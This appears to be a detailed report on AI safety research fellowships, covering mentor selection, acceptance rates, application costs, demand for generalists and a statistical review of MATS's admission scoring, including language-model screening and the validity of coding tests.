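A reader objected that outsiders could not judge the first step in this process because MATS described the advisors only as a group, saying, for example, that some had worked at an AI company or were interested in a certain field. The reader wanted MATS to name them. That seems reasonable, since the names would show whether advisors and successful mentors tended to share employers or opinions. MATS had said it could not reveal what an advisor thought of a particular candidate, but it could publish a list of advisors without doing that.

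### Why programs turn mentors away

MATS accepted 27% of the people who applied to mentor in winter 2026, compared with 100% in summer 2022. The earlier figure is a poor baseline, because Kidd chose that summer's mentors mostly from people whose work was already familiar. Still, it seems odd for MATS to reject so many candidates when it has long described mentor time as its bottleneck.

One likely reason people mentor is that it takes much less time than managing an employee. A mentor who gives a fellow 1.5 hours a week for 10 weeks spends 15 hours in total. Giving an employee the same attention for 46 working weeks would take 69 hours in the first year alone, and most new employees need more. SPAR reduces the commitment further by letting mentors advertise a project, look at the applicants and withdraw if they don't want any of them. This would explain how organisations with nobody free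 to supervise a junior employee can still have staff who offer to mentor.

The mentors' survey fits this explanation but doesn't directly test it, because MATS did not ask mentors whether they would have supervised the same person as an employee. The answers also suggest that even these few hours are not easy to find, because nearly every mentor would have taken the time for another fellow from their own research. Most MATS fellows now stay for an extension, so their mentors commit to more than ten weeks.

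Offers also differ in quality. MATS's advisors rated some prospective mentors much higher than others, and SPAR can offer so many projects partly because it accepts mentors with less experience. Someone with a low rating from MATS could still be a good mentor, because MATS also considers whether the research is worth doing. A patient supervisor could therefore lose a place to a less attentive one whose subject the advisors preferred.

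Funding also limited how many mentors and fellows MATS accepted. In winter 2023–24, it could not afford as many fellows as its chosen mentors wanted, so most mentors received fewer than their maximum. The last applicants it turned down were generally "quite talented". The following winter, MATS set its cut-offs of 5 and 7 partly to keep the number of fellows to about 80. With more money, it might therefore have accepted a mentor with an average of 6.

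The pattern may have continued in 2026. Mentor candidates for winter 2024–25 wanted an average of about 2.6 fellows each, while the summer 2026 cohort had 1.2 fellows per mentor. The difference is partly due to mentors sharing fellows. In the largest stream, for example, researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere mentor many projects together.

Many people in the field are willing to mentor for a few hours a week, but MATS's advisors rate only some of them highly. In at least some cohorts, MATS couldn't fund all the fellows that even these highly rated mentors would have taken.

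### How mentors determine what newcomers study

A program that selects mentors first decides much of what its fellows will work on. Pivotal, another research fellowship, used to choose fellows and then find them mentors. In *Applications open*, its call for the third quarter of 2025, it asked people to apply to particular mentors instead, so that projects would be well defined from the start. It still offered to match people who preferred that, but suggested that they also apply to ERA. Anthropic's program uses the company's own researchers as mentors. Anthropic widened the program's range of subjects by adding mentors in areas such as security and model welfare (whether AI systems have interests that matter morally).

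MATS has deliberately used its choice of mentors to change its mix of research. In winter 2023–24, 52% of fellows' final talks involved interpretability, and the whole first day of the symposium was about it. Mechanistic interpretability alone featured in 37%. Many applicants and mentors wanted to work on it, but MATS decided it had too large a share of the research. MATS planned to support more work on evaluations, oversight and control, and to bring in governance mentors.

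The following winter, interpretability researchers were less likely than other candidates to become mentors, while those working on evaluations, oversight and control were more likely to. But once MATS had assigned fellows to mentors, interpretability had a larger share of the fellows than of the mentors, and governance had a smaller one. A mentor with five fellows affects the mix of research more than two mentors with one fellow each, so a program has to watch how many fellows each mentor gets as well as which mentors it accepts.

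A cohort's research can also change when its mentors change their minds. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had largely moved away from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks and now preferred to start with a practical safety problem and measure progress on it. This change affected two streams, though both still came under interpretability. In Nanda's stream for summer 2026, fellows could study a model's internal workings, or just read and edit its written reasoning if that worked better. Conmy's stream tested whether interpretability methods did better than simpler ones. Conmy also planned to interview people who had done Nanda's trial project but whom Nanda could not take.

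Pranjal Garg studied these choices after spending months applying for short research jobs in AI safety. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, 2026) labels the publicly listed projects and mentor streams from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp (a part-time online program) by research theme. Garg thinks of a fellowship project as "more like a bet than a menu", since it shows what a senior researcher considers worth a newcomer's time.

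Public lists are a good guide to what mentors want to supervise, but a rougher one to what fellows do. A SPAR project may occupy one person for five hours a week, while a MATS stream may have several people working full time. Counting each as one entry gives SPAR mentors' preferences too much weight. Some SPAR projects never start because the mentor rejects every applicant. In MATS's largest stream, dozens of researchers pitch their ideas only after the fellows arrive, so the public description can't show which projects the fellows will choose.

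Themes also overlap, and SPAR lists the Berkeley project on detecting deception under alignment, control and mechanistic interpretability. Only about 13% of SPAR's projects in spring 2026 were in interpretability, far below its share of talks at MATS two years earlier. But SPAR offers much more policy work than MATS did then, so the difference doesn't show that interest in interpretability has fallen.

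Even a mentor who chooses the subject can't fully control what kind of work gets done. Fellows looking for a job or an extension need results they can show, which gives them a reason to avoid slow, uncertain questions. For a recent cohort, one MATS mentor chose people who would be happy to spend the entire program thinking, without feeling they had to produce anything.

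## The spread of fellowships after 2023

By 2023, MATS, ERA and PIBBSS had shown that a small staff could run a mentored fellowship for a few dozen people. Over the next three years, other organisations started similar programs and several older programs grew. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies how governments and companies should manage AI, now runs cohorts in Britain and the United States. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presents projects by 36 fellows, and its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presents projects by another 16. In Massachusetts, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) takes up to 15 fellows at a time and offers extensions of up to four months.

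These are the main in-person programs still running, with the year by which each had started:

| Program | Started by | Place | Length | Field | Size and distinguishing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 2021 | Berkeley and London | 12 weeks | Technical, governance, security, biosecurity | 120 fellows in summer 2026; most stay for an extension |
| ERA | 2021 (as CERI) | Cambridge, England | 10 weeks | Technical AI safety and governance | Plans for 30 to 35 fellows; admits them before finding their mentors |
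| PIBBSS | 2022 | London and Cape Town | About three months | AI safety, drawing on other sciences | About 20 fellows in Cape Town; recruits experienced researchers |
| GovAI, UK | 2022 | London | January to April | AI governance | 36 fellows in winter 2026 |
| Astra | Winter 2023–24 | Berkeley | Five months | Technical research, security, fieldbuilding and others | Also takes people who want to found organisations |
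| LASR Labs | 2024 | London | 13 weeks | Technical | Small teams take a project to publication |
| Pivotal | 2024 | London | 9 weeks | Technical and policy | About 25 fellows; extensions of up to six months |
| CBAI | 2025 | Cambridge, Massachusetts | February to April | AI safety | Up to 15 fellows; those with local mentors work in the mentor's lab at least one day a week |
| GovAI, US | 2026 | Washington, DC | June to August | AI governance | 16 fellows in 2026 |

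The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) runs another policy fellowship. AI companies have also started their own fellowships, and OpenAI's pilot runs from September 2026 to February 2027.

Unlike MATS and Pivotal, where people apply to particular mentors, LASR Labs accepts applicants first, has them form teams, and then matches each team with a project. An applicant who blogs as yeedrag thought this was risky for anyone who already knew what they wanted to study.

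### Shared offices

A shared office can give a new fellowship much of what it needs, including desks and mentors who already work in the building. In London, Pivotal and LASR Labs use LISA, where PIBBSS held its 2024 fellowship and many MATS fellows have spent their extensions. Constellation hosts Astra in its Berkeley office. ERA shares the Meridian office in Cambridge with the Cambridge AI Safety Hub and several independent projects, and has called it an ideal place to find mentors and research managers.

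Fellows benefit from these offices too. On its *Summer 2025* page, MATS urged people to attend in person because daily contact with the cohort and others in the field was a core part of the program. In the 2022 survey of existential-risk fellows, though, a week or two in person seemed to bring most of the useful contacts. MARS, a mentorship program for students, starts with two weeks in Cambridge and then continues online, which may be a cheap way to get most of the same contacts. But the survey covered only contacts with other fellows, and someone who spends three months at LISA or Constellation can also meet future employers.

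The offices also keep fellowships concentrated in a few expensive cities. Ochotnicka, who has experience in program and event management, pointed out that people with families, jobs and mortgages often can't move to California for a few months. Some programs are based elsewhere, such as PIBBSS's winter cohort in Cape Town and a fellowship run by Sydney AI Safety.

### Remote programs

SPAR and AI Safety Camp do not offer housing or a stipend, so they can add participants cheaply. By comparison, stipends alone for MATS's 120 summer fellows came to about $1.8 million. For autumn 2025, SPAR offered more than 80 projects, nearly double the previous round, and expected to accept over 200 people. A year later it expected to accept well over 500. Kairos, the nonprofit that runs SPAR, had only three employees in January 2026 and was also supporting organisers of university groups.

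A remote project also lets people keep their job or stay at university, but they have less time for research and less help when they get stuck. Kairos (2026) plans to hire research managers for SPAR's less experienced mentors and says it should be less frugal with expenses such as computing. These changes would make SPAR more like the full-time fellowships, but each additional participant would cost more.

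### How many fellows there are

*AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (Topaz, agucova and Bates, April 2026) estimated that more than 20 research fellowships had launched over the past few years and that 2,000 to 2,500 people would take part in 2026. The estimate covers 20 named programs. It is a projection from public and private information, partly based on trends in data that ended in late 2024, rather than a count of people who had finished a fellowship. If it adds up each program's places, it double-counts anyone who does two fellowships in a year.

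The 20 programs include full-time ones such as MATS and Astra, but also SPAR, AI Safety Camp and MARS. The known 2026 cohorts at MATS (winter and summer), GovAI, Pivotal, PIBBSS and CBAI add up to about 320 in-person places:

87 + 120 + 36 + 16 + 25 + 20 + 15 = 319

This total leaves out MATS's autumn cohort, Astra, LASR Labs, ERA, Anthropic's program and several others. Even if including them tripled the total, fewer than half of the estimated 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would be attending in person. Most are probably working remotely, many of them part-time and unpaid.

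Describing them all as fellows can therefore be misleading. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) sorts programs into a grid by subject and by how prepared applicants should be. It puts SPAR and AI Safety Camp at the same level as ERA. One reader called this "wild" and would have separated part-time unpaid programs from competitive full-time ones, with a few elite fellowships above both. SPAR participants also typically work at most half as many hours a week as full-time fellows.

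A sizeable share of the programs focus on governance. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) found 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy work, and guessed that a few hundred people finish them each year. Not all of these are research fellowships, since some place people in government offices.

### Why there are so many

Public interest in AI risk grew quickly. Topaz and colleagues credit more capable models and widely read works such as *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. SPAR received 2,400 applications for one round and 6,000 for the next, six months later. According to Kairos, many applicants attributed their interest to recent events, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

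Funders also paid for growth. In 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Kairos $50 million for two years. Such grants look more attractive now partly because participants seem to move into full-time work sooner. Kairos once thought its most promising participants would take one to three years to start having an impact, and now estimates five to nine months. The estimate is informal and covers only a small group, roughly the top tenth of participants in SPAR's case, and Kairos has an obvious interest in a low figure.

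New organisers could copy a tested format and share some of the admissions work. Astra, for example, accepts the references and coding test scores that applicants have already submitted to MATS. One person complained about "the growing list of MATS clones". Another replied that this was unfair to AI Safety Camp, which was older and quite different.

TilmanR, who had organised Pivotal's first fellowship, argued in *TilmanR's Shortform* for starting new programs as well as expanding the old ones. TilmanR thought many capable people would never apply to MATS or Astra because they couldn't relocate or didn't think they were the kind of person those programs wanted. Fellowships for debaters, historians or financial traders might reach some of them. TilmanR acknowledged that nobody knew how many people the field was losing this way.

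A reader argued that if the field can't pay for enough jobs, people may finish a fellowship, find no work in AI safety and lose most of what they learned. More fellowships would help only if employers could hire more former fellows, and a new program can usually start faster than employers can grow.

### Acceptance rates

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022. In summer 2025, it accepted 4.3% of those who started an application, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. The number of fellows roughly tripled over that period, from 31 to about 100, so these rates imply that applications grew about 25-fold, from roughly 90 to more than 2,000.

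| Program | Cohort | Share accepted | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Summer 2022 | 33% | Applicants |
| CERI | Summer 2022 | 3.7% | 24 places, about 650 applicants |
| ERA | Summer 2023 | 5.6% | 31 fellows, 556 applicants |
| MATS | Summer 2025 | 4.3% | Everyone who entered the first stage |
| MATS | Summer 2025 | About 7% | Only those who completed every stage |
| SPAR | Autumn 2025 | About 18% | An applicant's report |
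| Pivotal | 2026 | About 3% | The program's usual rate |
| SPAR | Autumn 2026 | Over 8% | More than 500 expected places, 6,000 applications |

MATS had an unusually high acceptance rate in 2022. CERI was already rejecting more than 96% of its applicants that summer, so the rate at MATS probably fell partly because a new program was becoming well known. The change at SPAR may matter more to newcomers, because people who can't get into a full-time fellowship often apply there for their first research experience.

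Each program's acceptance rate also makes the field look harder to enter than it is for a strong candidate, because the same people apply to many programs. In one season, yeedrag applied to seven and got offers from SPAR, Astra and ERA. ERA accepted about 1% of its applicants, by yeedrag's estimate. Someone with three offers can accept only one full-time place, so the other programs offer theirs to someone else.

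This may help explain why, as Żurek found, many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants yet several leave places unfilled. Żurek suspects that some governance programs have trouble finding people who meet their basic requirements. If so, adding places at those programs would not help the applicants they reject.

An organiser at Pivotal guessed in late 2025 that acceptance rates across the field had stayed roughly constant for two years because programs had grown along with interest. Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. The organiser thought the best fellows were stronger than before, but the last person admitted was about as good.

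That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from a constant acceptance rate. A program that keeps accepting 3% of applicants will have to lower its standard if most of the new applicants are weak, and will accept better people than before if most are strong. Kairos reports that good applications to its programs have increased, but more slowly than applications overall. A program that grew as fast as its total applications might therefore have become slightly easier for a good candidate to enter, even though its acceptance rate stayed the same.

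### What it costs to apply

yeedrag spent 22 hours applying to MATS: four on the general application, 13 on questions for particular streams, two on a programming test and three on a work test for a mentor. MATS turned yeedrag down. Astra took 17.5 hours, including the two for the programming test, which also counted for MATS. SPAR took nine hours and ERA only three and a half. The seven applications took about 60 hours altogether, or a week and a half of full-time work.

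Applications could take up a very large amount of time across the field. One applicant, yeedrag, spent eight hours on the written application to SPAR. If all 6,000 applications in autumn 2026 had taken that long, they would have used 48,000 hours, as much as 120 full-time fellows work in ten weeks. Many people probably spent less time, since yeedrag applied to five projects.

Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship* offers a way to decide whether an application is worth the time. It treats applying as a bet, which works out as follows:

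Expected value = chance of acceptance × (stipend and expenses + other benefits − value of the alternative) + value of information − cost of applying

The other benefits include contacts, mentoring and any good the research might do. The information is what applicants learn about their own suitability, even from a rejection, which Pivotal values at £10. In one of its examples, an undergraduate has a 2% chance of getting in and would spend four hours applying, at £20 an hour. The fellowship would provide £7,500 in pay and expenses and £8,000 in other benefits, while the student's alternative is a part-time job paying £3,000:

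0.02 × (£7,500 + £8,000 − £3,000) + £10 − £80 = £180

The student should apply, and would break even with only about a 0.6% chance of getting in. In another example, a professional has a 10% chance but would give up £16,000 in salary. If the professional's time is worth £60 an hour, a three-hour application has an expected value of −£20 and a two-hour application has one of £40.

These results depend heavily on numbers that applicants must guess. Without the £8,000 of other benefits, the student's application would be worth only £20. Pivotal concedes that the chance of acceptance is hard to judge, and that confident people may ignore the base rate while capable people may underestimate themselves.

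An applicant whose discouragement had prompted the post thought Pivotal had made applying look too attractive, because many job seekers would otherwise spend the time on a different application, where they might have a better chance and learn more from getting an interview. The applicant also suspected that a few exceptional candidates had a good chance while most had almost none, and pointed out that repeated rejection is demotivating. The organiser replied that people could account for most of this by valuing their time more highly. That works for someone who knows their own chances, but an average of 3.5% could mean a 20% chance for one person and almost no chance for another.

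In response to its own calculation, Pivotal shortened the main form for summer 2026 so that most people could finish it in under an hour. It also cut each mentor's section to 15 to 30 minutes. Some of these sections had previously taken up to 90 minutes.

Programs could also make more use of applications they reject. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* compares rejection letters from about 20 organisations. Nearly all of them encouraged people to reapply, and almost half recommended BlueDot, which is little help to someone who has already taken its courses. Żurek suggested letting applicants who narrowly missed a place go straight to the interview stage at another program. Kairos is building a database, Talent Commons, that would let organisations share information about applicants who agree to it. But programs would have to trust each other's judgment, and a shared record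 could spread one program's mistakes to others.

### The advice to stop applying

*Stop Applying And Get To Work* recommends that people who keep getting rejected choose a risk they want to reduce, find out who is already working on it, and offer those people specific help. Its author had spent about seven months applying for jobs and fellowships and concluded that the process rewarded looking competent over being useful. A supporter of this advice described handing over an organisation that runs online AI safety resources to Bryce Robertson, a volunteer who had helped with it competently and went on to improve it.

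The advice was for people who could afford to work unpaid, and many replies were about those who couldn't. One reader had seen people feel pressured to leave jobs or degrees even though this would have put their families in financial trouble. Others suggested spending four to eight hours a week on a project alongside a job, or saving enough to live on for at least six months longer than planned. Another reader warned that people doing policy work without contacts or experience could cause harm. The author's example of low-risk help was offering to fix mistakes on an organisation's website.

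One reader proposed that programs link to the post in their rejection letters, but another thought applicants might take it to mean "you should totally do it for free instead". Readers also disagreed about what kept newcomers out. One blamed a lack of money for jobs, while others thought there was enough money but too few people to mentor newcomers or judge their work.

The post in effect recommends cold emails, which MATS's application form was meant to replace. If the main shortage is of mentors, this advice can help only some of the people who follow it. A volunteer who needs no guidance saves an organisation time, but thousands of newcomers writing to the same few hundred researchers would use up the mentoring time that fellowships try to ration.

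### Researchers and generalists

Topaz and colleagues argue that the field now has a more serious shortage of generalists, people who can run programs, manage staff, organise events or start organisations, than of researchers. They count about seven fellowships for work other than research, with around 300 fellows in 2026. These include Tarbell for journalists, Talos for European policy and Pathfinder for university organisers. Most Pathfinder participants still want to become researchers, and Topaz and colleagues estimate that only five to ten generalists a year are hired to build the field through Pathfinder and Astra combined.

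The difference in places doesn't by itself prove a shortage. According to the post, a few hundred people do non-research work in AI safety, compared with a few thousand researchers, so the fellowships are divided in roughly the same proportion as the jobs. The post has better evidence from hiring: research vacancies reportedly often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies may attract hundreds of applicants but at most five who meet the main requirements. This is based on the authors' own experience and on conversations with about 30 senior people. The post also announced a new program for generalists.

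Opinions differ on what those requirements should be. Topaz and colleagues accept that finance or legal staff can come from outside the field, but think program managers need a detailed understanding of AI safety and a strong commitment to its goals. *AI safety is maturing*, based on interviews with eight organisations, reports that several people thought a capable senior professional could learn enough about the field in weeks, whereas good judgment and outside contacts took years to acquire. A reader of Żurek's post similarly pointed to the many experienced organisers in environmental, labour and religious movements, and suggested that AI safety might be looking for staff in the wrong places.

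Some people who hire in the field would still choose a researcher, because they find it easier to teach a researcher to manage than to teach a manager the technical knowledge needed to set priorities. That argument is stronger for someone directing research than for someone running a conference. This preference also gives people who want to manage a reason to apply for research fellowships, where they compete with people who want to do research.

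The Generator Residency, which Kairos and Constellation ran in Berkeley from June to August 2026, was one response. Residents spent the first few weeks proposing projects and meeting people in the field, then carried out the projects with a budget and advice from experienced generalists. Kairos put the number of applications at 1,500, correcting a rumour of 6,000. With 27 residents, the acceptance rate was about 1.8%, lower than at most research fellowships.

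*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes their work. Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety and used their answers to design a course for new managers. Matt Handzel recruited staff for a new organisation as its founder's chief of staff. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton organised a three-day workshop for experienced professionals considering a move into the field. Bryan Sukidi built Talent Commons. Many of the projects were meant to bring more people into the field or help them find jobs, so the projects' value will depend partly on whether the field can employ them.

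Kairos and Constellation hoped that most residents looking for work would have full-time jobs at useful organisations within 12 months, which nobody can check until August 2027. Other programs have also created places for generalists. MATS added its track for founders and fieldbuilders in autumn 2026, and Gen Stream started in London, partly because Generator runs only once a year, in the United States. For summer 2027, GovAI is offering places in London to people who work in communications, policy, operations and program management, according to Larkin.

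## How applicants are chosen and how well the choice predicts performance

Fellowships with thousands of applicants have to decide which applications mentors should read. In 2022, MATS mentors chose fellows largely by their answers to questions the mentors had written. By 2026, language models screened and scored applications before most mentors saw them.

### From essay questions to central review

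*My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant's account of the summer 2024 round, describes a quick form followed weeks later by an invitation to choose mentors. Ten of the first 18 mentors asked written questions, which called for answers ranging from a few sentences to several hundred words.

Questions like these let each mentor look for what a particular project needed. But they gave mentors a lot to read, and a good essay is weak evidence that someone can program. After winter 2023–24, MATS planned to test more applicants' software engineering in advance. For cohorts 7.0 to 9.0 (winter 2024–25 to winter 2026), it used a standard programming test from CodeSignal. Streams still reviewed their own applicants in 7.0 and 8.0. MATS added a partial central review in 9.0 and fully centralised the process for 10.0 (summer 2026).

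A central review can hold all applicants to the same standard. After its 2023 round, ERA recommended a simpler way to improve consistency, which was to have one person mark a given question for every applicant.

The details of the 10.0 process come from an unsigned analysis of MATS data, dated May 10, 2026, that MATS does not appear to have published. The analysis covers cohorts 6.0 to 10.0 and was meant to help design admissions for autumn 2026. Its conclusions sometimes go beyond what its tables show, so the figures deserve more weight than the summaries.

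Applicants to 10.0 first described their background and motivation and picked one or more tracks. A language model rejected those who clearly fell below a minimum standard and suggested streams for the rest. Language models then scored the remaining applications against rubrics, which are written descriptions of what earns each score. People who did well enough applied to particular streams, where mentors reviewed and ranked them, often after an interview or a work test. *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, one part of the analysis, gives these numbers:

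| Stage | People | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | |
| Passed the language-model screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Went on to the streams | 804 | 40% |
| Considered further by at least one stream | 519 | 65% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 36% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 67% |

The other 63 people mentors ranked went on a waiting list. Elsewhere the author says about 600 people advanced to the streams, which is close to the 638 in the empirical track alone. About 6% of the people who selected the empirical track received an offer, compared with 4% for policy and strategy and 2% for computing infrastructure. These groups overlap because applicants could select several tracks.

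The first screen removed only a tenth of applicants, so most of the automated selection happened in the scoring. According to *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, mentors ranked only about 3% of the applicants the model recommended for their streams, and almost nobody it advised against.

### The composite score

In the empirical track, applicants received a single composite score from 0 to 4:

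Composite = 0.50 × (research skills × relevance) + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Relevance is 1.0 if the applicant's experience bears directly on the streams they want, 0.85 if it is in an adjacent area, and 0.60 if it is distant.

Take an invented applicant, a physicist who scores 3 for research skills, 2 for machine-learning engineering, 3 for software engineering, 4 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills. The physicist's research is in an adjacent area:

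Technical execution = 0.50 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.20 × 4 = 2.7

Composite = 0.50 × (3 × 0.85) + 0.35 × 2.7 + 0.15 × 3 = 2.67

Empirical applicants who reached the streams averaged about 2.46, so the physicist would probably reach them too. The physicist's score would fall to 2.30 if the language model rated the same research as distant, and rise to 2.90 if the model rated it as directly relevant. That difference of 0.60 is more than the physicist could gain from three more points in machine-learning engineering.

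The formula therefore works against the kind of people PIBBSS recruits. A distinguished biologist with a 4 for research skills and experience in a distant field gets slightly less credit for research than someone with a 2.5 and directly relevant experience. That may be reasonable for a 12-week program, because fellows have little time to learn a new field, but it makes the judgment of relevance one of the most important in the process.

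### How well the score matched mentors' choices

The measure used here is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom they did not, counting a tie as half. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1.

*Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that the composite had an AUC of 0.82 among all 1,683 empirical applicants. Among the 791 who went on to apply to streams (a broader count than the one above), the AUC was 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.72).

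The higher figure is partly circular, as the author acknowledges. The composite helped decide whose applications mentors saw, and mentors could not rank people they never saw. Suppose that exactly the 791 highest scorers had gone on, and that mentors had then picked 147 of them by lottery. Of the 1,536 people not picked, 892 would have scored below everyone who was, and the other 644 would have scored lower about half the time:

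AUC = (892 + 644 ÷ 2) ÷ 1,536 = 0.79

A score unrelated to what mentors wanted would thus have looked almost as good as the real one. MATS did not apply the cut that strictly. The author writes that the lowest three-fifths of scorers essentially never reached the streams, but 16% of the lowest fifth did, as did about 30% of each of the next two fifths. If random scores had been used to admit applicants to the streams in those proportions, they would still have produced an AUC of roughly 0.7.

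The figure of 0.68 is a fairer measure, though a modest result. Given one applicant whom mentors ranked and one whom they didn't, the composite would put them in the wrong order about a third of the time. The figure also measures only how well the composite agrees with mentors' choices. Mentors' and language models' assessments drew on much of the same evidence, so they could agree and still be wrong about who would do good research.

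MATS set the weights in the composite by judgment. *Are the composite weights right?* tests alternatives on 480 applicants with complete scores. Weighting all five components equally worked just as well, with an AUC of 0.675 against 0.674. Weights fitted to mentors' choices reached 0.71, but the confidence intervals overlap, and a formula usually performs better on the data used to fit it. The fitted formula gave machine-learning engineering a slightly negative weight after accounting for the other scores. This could mean that MATS overvalued it, or only that it overlaps with the other technical scores.

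A single set of weights also has to suit mentors with different priorities. Mentors in interpretability streams valued mathematics and relevant research most, while those in control and oversight streams favoured software engineering and soft skills.

The author also proposes using the composite as a hard floor for future cohorts, arguing that people in the bottom several tenths of those sent on "essentially never get ranked". The table in *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* doesn't support this. Mentors ranked 32 of the 173 people in the lowest three tenths (18%) and 98 of the 402 above them (24%), so a floor at the 30th percentile would have removed a quarter of the people whom mentors ranked. Some low scorers came through special routes, so a floor might exclude a smaller share of the ranked people among ordinary applicants, but the table does not separate the two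 groups.

### References, second attempts and AI-written answers

Mentors ranked 15% of returning applicants, compared with 6% of first-timers. Part of the difference arose before mentors were involved, because returning applicants had higher composite scores. Even among applicants who reached the streams, mentors ranked 26% of returning applicants and 15% of first-timers. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* calls this gap narrow, but it is still large. People may improve between attempts, or those with little chance may not try again.

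Applicants with a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation were also more likely to be ranked. In cohort 9.0, mentors later gave the 32 fellows with such a reference an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, and the other 54 an average of 7.31. But *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that knowing about the reference added no predictive value to the scores reviewers had already given. It still recommends pointing these references out to reviewers. That would risk favouring people for their contacts, although MATS began partly to help people who had none.

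Language models have made written answers harder to interpret. MATS ran applicants' text through Pangram, a tool that estimates whether AI wrote it, and Pangram flagged at least one answer from 37% of the applicants it could check. On the most widely answered question, mentors later ranked 5% of applicants whose answers were flagged and 10% of those whose answers appeared human (*Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*). The tool makes mistakes, particularly with people who write in a second language and use AI to correct their English. The lower success rate may reflect weaker applications, so it doesn't prove that anyone penalised AI use.

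Some streams also used a test of research taste, in which applicants assessed a hypothetical research direction. It had an AUC of 0.63, about the same as the composite for the same people, and the two scores were almost unrelated, so the test is a promising addition (*Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*). But 24 people whom MATS flagged for misusing AI averaged 64 points, the same as the honest applicants in the top category. Mentors ranked only three of the 24. The scores suggest that language models could already do this test about as well as the best applicants, so its value depends on catching people who use them.

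For autumn 2026, MATS told applicants not to use language models for any part of the application unless a form or test explicitly allowed it. MATS said it monitored for such use and might disqualify those who broke the rule.

### The coding test and mentors' ratings

Mentors rate their fellows during the program, so MATS can compare those ratings with what it knew at admission. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* does this for the three cohorts that took the same CodeSignal test:

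| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows compared with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8.0 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9.0 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

The correlation here is Spearman's, which compares fellows' rankings on two measures. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Applicants with higher test scores were considerably more likely to get in, but mentors rated them no higher than fellows with lower scores. The author calls this the "CodeSignal paradox".

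The first half is unsurprising because reviewers in those cohorts had the test scores. The second half is fairly well supported, even though each cohort is small. With 70 people, chance can easily move a correlation by more than 0.2 in either direction, but the three correlations average about −0.09, give or take 0.14, which makes a substantial positive correlation among admitted fellows unlikely.

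The author recommends dropping the test or giving it much less weight. In 10.0, which used a different CodeSignal test, the score was already a weaker predictor of mentors' choices. Its AUC among applicants to streams was 0.61, and adding it to the composite improved the AUC by only about 0.01 (*Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*).

A comparison from 10.0 is more favourable to the test. MATS advanced 14 people to the streams because of their coding scores, although their composite scores were too low, and mentors ranked five of them. Mentors ranked none of the 14 people with the lowest composite scores among those who had advanced in the ordinary way. The numbers are tiny, and the comparison again measures only mentors' choices.

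### What range restriction can hide

Only admitted applicants receive performance ratings, and they tend to have good test scores. If a program admits only good programmers, its ratings can't show how badly poor programmers would have done. Statisticians call this range restriction, and it is a familiar problem in personnel testing. The US Navy's *ASVAB Validation Technical Report*, on a test used to assign recruits to jobs, has an appendix about it.

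When a program selects people on the test score itself, a standard formula estimates what the correlation would have been among all applicants:

R = rU ÷ √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among the people admitted, and U is the spread (standard deviation) of test scores among all applicants divided by the spread among those admitted. Suppose the correlation among fellows is 0.20 and applicants' scores are twice as spread out as fellows' scores:

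R = 0.20 × 2 ÷ √(1 + 0.04 × 3) = 0.40 ÷ 1.058 = 0.38

A test that looked weak would in fact be moderately useful. The formula is for ordinary (Pearson) correlations, so it applies only roughly to the rank correlations in the analysis.

Range restriction matters most in *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, which checks the composite against an outside measure. In that study, 87 applicants took a five-hour research engineering test designed by other organisations, and their results had a correlation of 0.05 with the composite. The author warns that range restriction is severe because all 87 had already passed several rounds of selection. If the true spread was twice as large, the corrected correlation would be 0.10, and the confidence interval would widen from between −0.17 and 0.26 to between −0.33 and 0.48. The result is therefore compatible with the composite being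 useless or quite good at predicting test scores.

The same formula does not make the CodeSignal test look useful. It leaves a correlation of zero unchanged and would turn one of −0.18 into −0.34, which would mean that better programmers made considerably worse fellows. However, MATS did not select on the test alone, and selecting on several criteria can make a useful test look useless. Someone with a poor coding score gets in only if they are outstanding in another way, so the weaker programmers among the fellows tend to have the best research judgment.

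Suppose that coding and judgment are unrelated among applicants and equally spread out, and that performance depends on both, with coding mattering three-quarters as much as judgment. The program adds the two scores and admits the top 5%. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the results are:

| | Correlation between coding and performance |
|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.60 |
| Admitted fellows | About 0 |

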